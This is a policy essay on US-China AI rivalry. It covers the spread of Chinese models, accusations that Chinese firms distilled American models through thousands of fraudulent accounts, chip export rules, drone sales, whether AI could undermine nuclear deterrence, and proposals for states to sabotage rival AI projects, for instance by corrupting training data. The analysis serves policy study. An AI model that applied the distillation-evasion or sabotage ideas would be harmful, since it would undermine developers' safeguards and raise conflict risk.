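CNAS's *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks* (2026) reports that Chinese models' share of global AI workloads rose from 1 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent a year later. The 30 percent figure probably overstates their popularity. The numbers resemble those from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models. Chinese open-weight models' share there reached nearly 30 percent in some weeks of 2025 but averaged about 13 percent over the year. OpenRouter's figures also leave out ordinary use of chatbots such as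 ChatGPT.

The House committees' chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later spent about $5 billion to remove it. A model is usually easier to replace than a cell tower, since a programmer can often switch to another one by changing a few lines of code. Switching gets harder once a company has trained a model on its own data and built products around it. Hidden flaws may be the bigger worry, because nobody can reliably find them by inspecting a model's weights.

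### Training on a stronger model's answers

Distillation can transfer some of a closed model's abilities without its weights. A Reuters review in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University did this in 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to further train a version of Qwen. A team can reuse such examples without paying OpenAI again.

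Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this on a much larger scale, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If an average exchange contained 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the total would be about 16 billion. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on nearly 15 trillion tokens, or about 900 times as many. A company could therefore use Claude's answers to train a model to write better code or use tools, but not to replace the model's basic training or the compute that training requires.

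The American government went further in September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of making distillation the core of their strategy, probably with Beijing's knowledge. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek had distilled by the middle of 2025, but neither was released until later that year. This discrepancy doesn't disprove the general accusation, which matches Anthropic's, but it is a reason for caution about the details.

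ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited the country's own technological strength. In an official reply translated by CSET, China also complained of a double standard and argued that its models come out too soon after American ones for distillation to explain them. The timing argument is weak because a developer can collect a model's answers within weeks of its release and add them late in training. In private talks in July, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft.

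Distillation's contribution is harder to establish. An American official told Reuters it was the main reason China had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, data and model design. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the published accusations don't measure distillation's importance to China's AI sector as a whole.

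American companies' attempts to block distillation may provide better evidence of how much it has mattered. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next large model, partly because the safeguards had become more effective, a source told Reuters (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). If Chinese models fall steadily further behind as the safeguards improve, distillation probably mattered a great deal. However, chip restrictions tightened in the same month, so they could also explain a widening gap.

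A company that only trained its model to copy another model's answers would struggle to overtake it, but a model can also improve by practicing on problems with checkable answers. Kimi K3 beat every American model at designing web pages, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that because the Chinese distill American models, "they can never get ahead of us." The Shanghai researchers had a milder concern, that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

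Distillation may be especially useful to armed forces, which often need small models for particular jobs. Chinese military researchers have trained systems on answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to a review of more than 80 papers and patents reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). The resulting models can run on local computers, so the army can use them without a large data center.

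### Chips for sale and for rent

Since October 2022, the United States has required licenses to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. As TechSpot explains, Chinese companies could still legally rent Nvidia's chips over the internet from data center companies in countries allowed to buy them.

Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips that included Blackwells, the most advanced type, and a White House official said the chips were in Thailand. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that, after K3 appeared, the Commerce Department began to map how Chinese companies rented chips abroad. Some chips also reach China illegally. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found a consistent pattern of diversion in six months of public records and thinks the true volume is almost certainly higher than those records show.

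A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts the rentals. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced American chips needs a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides a significant amount of computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for a significant amount at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips of about the same speed, so a Chinese company would need almost three times the limit to repeat even that 2024 project on the same schedule.

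A company can't avoid the limit by splitting its work among data centers that operate as one system, because the rule counts their chips together. Data centers already above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but generally exempts companies with American headquarters. Enforcement will depend on what sellers know about their customers' customers, which may be hard to prove.

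Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. According to The Business Times' sources, it expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to computing abroad. Yearly releases would increase its lag behind the frontier but not double it. If each new model is five months behind at launch, moving from six-month to yearly releases would raise the average lag from eight months to 11, and the lag just before the next release from 11 months to 17. The lag would be longer if a shortage of compute also made each new model weaker at launch. China's overall lag could be shorter than Moonshot's, because another Chinese company might release a better model in the meantime.

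### Restricting chips while selling American AI

The United States is also trying to sell more AI abroad. In July 2025, President Trump ordered the government to promote exports of complete packages of American chips, models and software. A State Department spokesperson said the aim was to share the technology with "trusted foreign countries" while keeping it from adversaries, according to IBTimes UK. The government has repeatedly changed which exports it restricts. In January 2026, the Commerce Department began reviewing sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, Baker McKenzie reported. That November, it restricted the rental of similar chips. The same rule loosened control over software by removing a Biden-era export-control category for model weights.

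Supporters of chip controls argue that the controls preserve the American lead, including in military AI. McFaul and Bresnick reason that slowing commercial developers will also slow the Chinese army, because it adopts their models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, replies that the army can't rely on American chips and doesn't need them. Procurement records show that some military offices still want Nvidia chips. In 2024, one asked for access to a supercomputer with Nvidia chips that the United States had already restricted. McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that such records can't show how many chips the army has.

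Nvidia argues more broadly that the controls push China to make its own chips, and that the United States would do better to keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips. If Chinese chips became good enough, China could export them too, and the United States would lose both the sales and the ability to cut off anyone's supply. But China has wanted to make its own chips for at least a decade, and Beijing has recently told its AI companies to use fewer foreign ones, so selling more chips to China might not keep it dependent for long. DeepSeek's failure to train a model on Huawei's chips in 2025 also suggests that the controls hindered Chinese AI developers, even if they gave Huawei more customers.

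Both arguments can be right, because export controls probably slow Chinese AI for the next few years and strengthen Chinese chipmakers after that. The early slowdown matters more if AI becomes militarily decisive by 2030, while the stronger chipmakers matter more if adoption is gradual and takes decades.

Sebastian Mallaby raised a different objection on a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, arguing that Washington worries too much about staying ahead of China and too little about criminals and terrorists. If a Chinese company releases a model as capable as Mythos Preview with open weights, anyone will be able to use it without safeguards, a danger that a longer American lead would only delay. Mallaby would therefore loosen chip controls somewhat if China agreed in return to help prevent such releases.

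### Who sells armed drones

Countries can also buy autonomous weapons ready-made, and the AI leader isn't necessarily the main seller. CNAS found that Turkey accounted for about two-thirds of armed drone sales since 2018, China for about a quarter and the United States for less than a tenth.

American export policy was an important reason. Under the Missile Technology Control Regime, a 1987 agreement, the United States long refused most requests for drones that could carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometers. China never joined the agreement and sold drones to countries the United States had turned down, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Turkey joined, but its Bayraktar TB2 carries only about 150 kilograms, well below the limit. The United States has since loosened its policy.

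Imported drones can change wars in countries with little AI industry of their own. Azerbaijan used Turkish and Israeli drones to defeat Armenia in 2020. A year later, Ethiopia's government reportedly used Turkish, Iranian and Chinese drones to help stop rebel forces advancing on the capital. People flew most of these aircraft by remote control, so these wars show the effect of access to drones more than the effect of autonomy.

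Weapons that choose their own targets have been on the market for decades. In the 1990s Israel sold China the Harpy, a drone that circles until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into it without further orders. China later displayed a very similar weapon of its own, and neither weapon needed anything like a frontier model.

How much a country gains from imported weapons depends on its own industry. Iraq bought more than ten CH-4 drones from China, but in 2019 an American inspector general reported that maintenance problems had left only one fully working. Russia bought Shaheds from Iran in 2022, then built a factory with Iranian help and now makes thousands of similar drones a month.

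### Papers, people and stolen files

Published research gave developers everywhere a common starting point. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. Methods also spread from China to the United States. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it explained how it had trained the model to reason, and American developers could use its methods. Frontier companies now keep more of their methods secret, so published research probably spreads less know-how than it did.

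Scientists who work together also exchange knowledge that never appears in papers. William Hannas, a CSET analyst quoted in Profit's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, thinks the best Chinese and American researchers collaborate too much for China to be excluded from new developments. Excluding Chinese researchers would hurt the United States, since many of the people who build American models studied in China.

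Theft can transfer even the technology that companies guard most closely. In January 2026, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing more than two thousand pages of secrets about the company's AI chips and data centers while he was working with Chinese companies. Such documents could save a rival years of design work, but the rival would still need a factory able to make the chips. A rival with enough compute could run stolen model weights the day it got them.

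### What foreign policy experts expect

Experts disagree about whether frontier AI will spread. In spring 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations asked foreign policy experts how many actors would be able to build frontier models in 2035. Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that 46 percent expected only two or three, while 54 percent expected dozens of states and other groups. Only 10 percent chose a middle position, between 40 and 60 on a 100-point scale.

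The sample was far from representative. The Council received 362 responses, mostly from its own members and those of partner institutes. Among people who gave their details, 84 percent lived in North America and 41 percent were at least 65. Of the respondents aged 35 to 49, 61 percent expected concentration, compared with 53 percent of those aged 50 to 64 and 32 percent of those 65 or older. If the three age groups had equal weight, about 49 percent would expect concentration, so the small majority expecting spread comes mainly from the number of older respondents.

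The two or three actors could include a Chinese company, so a forecast of concentration doesn't necessarily imply American dominance either. The survey was also about who would be able to build frontier models, which is much harder than using them. Even if only two companies could build them, dozens of countries might buy access or download a slightly older model.

### The claim that spread weakens most

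The spread of AI models and products most weakens the claim that the leading country keeps the benefits of its discoveries to itself. The leader's companies have good reasons to sell abroad, and a rival often needs far fewer resources to use a discovery than to make it. This spread has less effect on the claim that the leader makes most discoveries first, because a follower gets each model only after the leader has used it for months.

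The spread of AI models weakens the claim that leading in AI would give a country dominance in autonomous weapons. This applies mainly if the United States leads, because China has the factories to make good use of a copied model.

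## Whether better autonomous weapons would mean dominance over a nuclear power

Better autonomous weapons could help a country win battles against a nuclear-armed rival, but they would not by themselves protect its cities from the rival's missiles. As long as enough of those missiles could get through, the winner would have to be careful about what it demanded.

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani made this case in a 2025 Foreign Affairs article, *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* In a later interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy said that contests between nuclear powers depend less on which side is stronger than on which side cares more and is willing to run a greater risk of nuclear war. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited power over Russia on the issues that matter most to Moscow. The United States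 and South Korea together have roughly 1,000 times North Korea's wealth and have similar trouble coercing it.

A country could still win a great deal under these conditions. If American drones sank a Chinese invasion fleet, China's leaders might accept losing the battle for Taiwan rather than start a nuclear war, and an American president might make the same choice if Chinese drones drove the US Navy out of the western Pacific. But if the winner then told the loser to disarm or change its government, the loser would have much more reason to threaten nuclear war.

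### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

For four years after the Second World War, only the United States had nuclear weapons. Secretary of State James Byrnes went to a conference in London in September 1945 hoping the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to bargain with. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his pocket, and the conference ended without agreement.

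The United States did not get much more from its monopoly in the following years. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, and tightened its hold on Eastern Europe. In June 1948 it blocked the roads and railways to West Berlin. The United States sent B-29s, the type of bomber that had destroyed Hiroshima, to Britain, but the ones it sent could not carry atomic bombs. An airlift of food and coal did the most to defeat the blockade. The monopoly may have discouraged a Soviet attack on Western Europe, though nobody knows whether Stalin would otherwise have ordered one. It didn't stop the Soviet Union from testing its own bomb in August 1949.

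The American nuclear monopoly achieved so little partly because the United States had few bombs, only nine in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later. In May 1949 an American military committee estimated that a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill as many as 2.7 million people and cut industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. The committee did not expect this to make the Soviet Union surrender or to keep its army out of Western Europe. Winter-Levy also gives political reasons: American leaders did not want to start another war and thought the public would not tolerate a surprise nuclear attack.

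An AI leader might be less constrained than the United States was during its nuclear monopoly. It could have large numbers of weapons ready, and a president might be more willing to disable a rival's missiles with a cyberattack than to destroy its cities. But the United States otherwise had a greater advantage in 1945 than an AI leader would have now. The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons then, while China has about 600 warheads. The American monopoly also lasted about four years, seven times as long as a seven-month lead in AI.

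### How complete a disarming attack would have to be

A country has a second-strike capability if enough of its nuclear forces would survive an attack for it to retaliate. An attacker could try to destroy those forces, cut them off from their commanders or shoot down the missiles they launch. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would let an attacker succeed, giving it a military advantage that "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents" (quoted in Amadori et al.). Pimpale (2026) also argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large AI lead could undermine the fear of retaliation that has restrained the great powers since the late 1950s.

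The attacker would need to be almost perfect. Suppose the defender has 100 missile launchers, and the attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each one.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 100 | Average number of survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | About 1 in 38,000 | 10 |
| 99% | 37% | 1 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.1 |

In practice the chances would not be independent. A decoy that fooled the attacker's AI once might fool it everywhere, so an attack that looked almost certain to succeed could fail badly. The attacker also could not rehearse against the real targets.

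### Finding submarines

Missile submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find. Seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals, so navies rely mainly on sound, and modern submarines are very quiet in a noisy ocean. AI might help by combining faint clues from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that look for wakes on the surface. But covering the oceans would take an enormous number of sensors and underwater drones, some of them in waters where the country that owns the submarines could sabotage them. It could also jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater speakers.

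Winter-Levy cites the analyst Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. If undersea sensing advanced ten times as fast, as Pruet and colleagues imagine, those 20 years would shrink to two, although decoys could also improve quickly.

The same lead would probably help the United States more than China. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. China has a similar problem because its submarines must pass between islands to reach the open Pacific, while American submarines have direct access to two oceans. However, China can keep its submarines close to home, where its own forces can protect them.

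### Finding mobile launchers

China and Russia also carry nuclear missiles on trucks. AI is well suited to finding these trucks because the United States collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and developers can train the software on pictures of the launchers China shows at parades.

The truck can keep moving after the software finds it. If it drives at 60 kilometers an hour and an American missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, it could be anywhere within 30 kilometers. If each warhead destroys any truck within 5 kilometers, covering that circle takes at least 36 warheads. If the satellite image is already half an hour old at launch, it takes at least 144. Faster analysis would help a lot, but even if the United States knew where every truck was at launch, attacking 100 of them this way would take 3,600 warheads, about twice as many as it has deployed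 on long-range missiles and bombers. The true number would be lower because trucks can't drive everywhere.

The defender can cheaply make the search harder by hanging nets over roads, building decoys, hiding trucks in tunnels and moving them at night. If a truck drives at 90 kilometers an hour, the minimum rises from 36 warheads to 81. An autonomous drone that followed each truck would lower that minimum more than a better image classifier would, but it would have to fly deep into China and survive there undetected.

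### Missile defense and command networks

A defense against a large nuclear attack would have to track hundreds of warheads moving at about 20 times the speed of sound and hit them within half an hour. If it stopped 99 percent of 600 warheads, six would still get through. AI could help tell warheads from decoys, but only with good data on the decoys, which the other side would hide or falsify. Aschenbrenner's robot factories might overwhelm the decoys by building thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile, but this would take time and be easy to see, and the rival could respond with weapons that avoid the interceptors, such as the nuclear-armed underwater drone Russia is developing.

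An attack on command networks could require much less industrial capacity. A model that excels at finding software vulnerabilities might help disable early-warning systems or delay an order to retaliate, giving the attacker time to destroy more launchers. Winter-Levy considers this the most plausible way for AI to threaten command systems, and also the hardest to assess. But governments use separate networks with different software, and some equipment that isn't digital. Some command bunkers are also about 700 meters underground and could survive a direct nuclear hit.

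Even a complete loss of communications might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions to follow if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

### Fast progress and partial success

These countermeasures take time, so the argument for deterrence is weaker if AI improves very quickly. Lalwani says that such rapid improvement could "really change the calculus". An attacker that used AI to extract more information from its existing satellite images might improve without its rival noticing, but the rival would notice if it filled the ocean with sensors. The attacker's leaders would still have to trust an untested system enough to risk losing their own cities.

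An attack might also be useful without being perfect. Many academics think losing even a few cities would be so terrible that a 90 percent success rate means little. American policy has long valued "damage limitation" more, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. If both sides believed AI had reduced likely American losses this much, American threats would become more credible. This seems a more realistic way for AI to increase a country's power over a nuclear rival than a flawless first strike.

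AI could also strengthen deterrence. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes an argument by the RAND researcher Edward Geist that AI may be better at deceiving an enemy than at seeing through deception. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, list such a "fog of war machine" among the weapons that might undermine deterrence. Both could be right, because false signals can hide a launcher from an attacker but can also confuse the people watching for an attack.

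Mistaken beliefs about AI may be the greater danger. A RAND paper summarized in *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018) found that the main hazard was AI encouraging people to take potentially apocalyptic risks, rather than machines starting a war themselves. A government that feared AI would make its missiles vulnerable might let junior officers launch them or keep its mobile launchers moving constantly. These measures would protect its ability to retaliate but make an accident more likely, even if the AI it feared didn't work.

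### Sabotage before the gap becomes decisive

A country that expected to lose its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack would have reason to act early. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argues that winning the AI race does not let a country rule its rival if advanced AI leaves deterrence intact, and that the race endangers everyone if AI breaks deterrence.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage a rival's attempt to build an AI that could give it complete dominance. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and think it already exists. A state would begin by spying on the rival's AI project. It might then secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's centrifuges. If that didn't work, it could openly attack a data center's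 cooling or power supply, and eventually fire missiles at the building. Knowing this, neither side would try to build such an AI.

The threat works only if a state knows when a rival is getting too close, which is much harder to detect than a missile launch. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, could only roughly estimate the company's speedup. Foreign spies would presumably know less, and their government might attack too late or attack a harmless project. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections, perhaps by AI systems that check a data center without revealing its secrets, but acknowledge that this idea is speculative.

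Sabotage may also delay a project only briefly, because the developer can restart training from a saved copy. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that a state could escalate or threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. This makes the threat stronger, but it also makes war more likely. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

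Hendrycks and colleagues want the great powers to agree not to fortify their data centers, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defenses in 1972. They also want developers to protect model weights from terrorists and criminals. These aims partly conflict, because better security against thieves also makes sabotage harder.

History gives some reason to doubt that a great power would attack. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s but did not do it, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, note that experts disagree dramatically about how likely preventive war is, with Hendrycks and his coauthors at the high end and a group led by Zachary Burdette of RAND at the low end. A Chinese attack on American data centers would risk an immediate war to avoid a danger that might never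 arrive.

### How a leader could reassure its rival

The leader could make such an attack less likely by convincing its rival that it would not use a decisive advantage to destroy the rival's government or end its independence. Patell and Guest call this strategy "restraint". They focus on the United States, but China would face much the same problem if it were ahead.

The leading country could easily make a promise, and might easily break it once nobody could punish it. The country's intentions could also change with a new president or with the experience of so much power. Spending money to show good faith doesn't solve this, because an aggressive country would gladly spend the same amount to avoid an attack until it was ready to dominate. China pledged in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and many American officials still don't rely on that pledge. Aschenbrenner's plan to offer China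 noninterference after the United States has clearly won would face the same doubts.

A penalty that applied only if the leader broke its promise would be more convincing. Patell and Guest suggest putting valuable assets in escrow, so that the leader would get them back only if it kept its word. But those assets might seem trivial compared with what the leader could gain from world domination. The leader could also build AI systems that refuse to help destroy another country. But developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and a rival would also need to know that the leader had no secret model without the restriction. Even a model that always refused could make scientific discoveries that its government then used in weapons.

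Partial reassurance might still be enough to prevent an attack, because a rival would already be uncertain about the threat. Suppose China thinks there is a 30 percent chance that AI can provide a decisive advantage, a 50 percent chance that the United States would then get it first, and a 40 percent chance that the United States would use it to destroy the Chinese state. The combined risk is 6 percent. If American assurances halved the last figure, the risk would fall to 3 percent. If China thought that attacking American data centers carried a 5 percent risk of its own destruction, waiting could then be the safer choice.

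### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent also said that competition over AI would not affect the agreement and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

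China's account is less specific. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the countries should work together on AI safety and ensure that AI always remains under human control, but it doesn't mention military decisions. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation.

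The understanding builds on earlier ones. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

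*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the new understanding will work. Bessent spoke of "any military decisions" but also of "major" military actions and operations, and he did not say what makes an operation major. A person might be "involved" by approving every target, or just by launching a swarm that then chooses its own targets. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* says that even for nuclear weapons, the principle of keeping a human in the loop has no agreed definitions or means of accountability.

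Checking compliance would also be difficult, because a drone may look the same whether a person or its software chooses the target. Even a strictly enforced rule would not reassure a country that feared a first strike, because a person could still order one that AI had planned.
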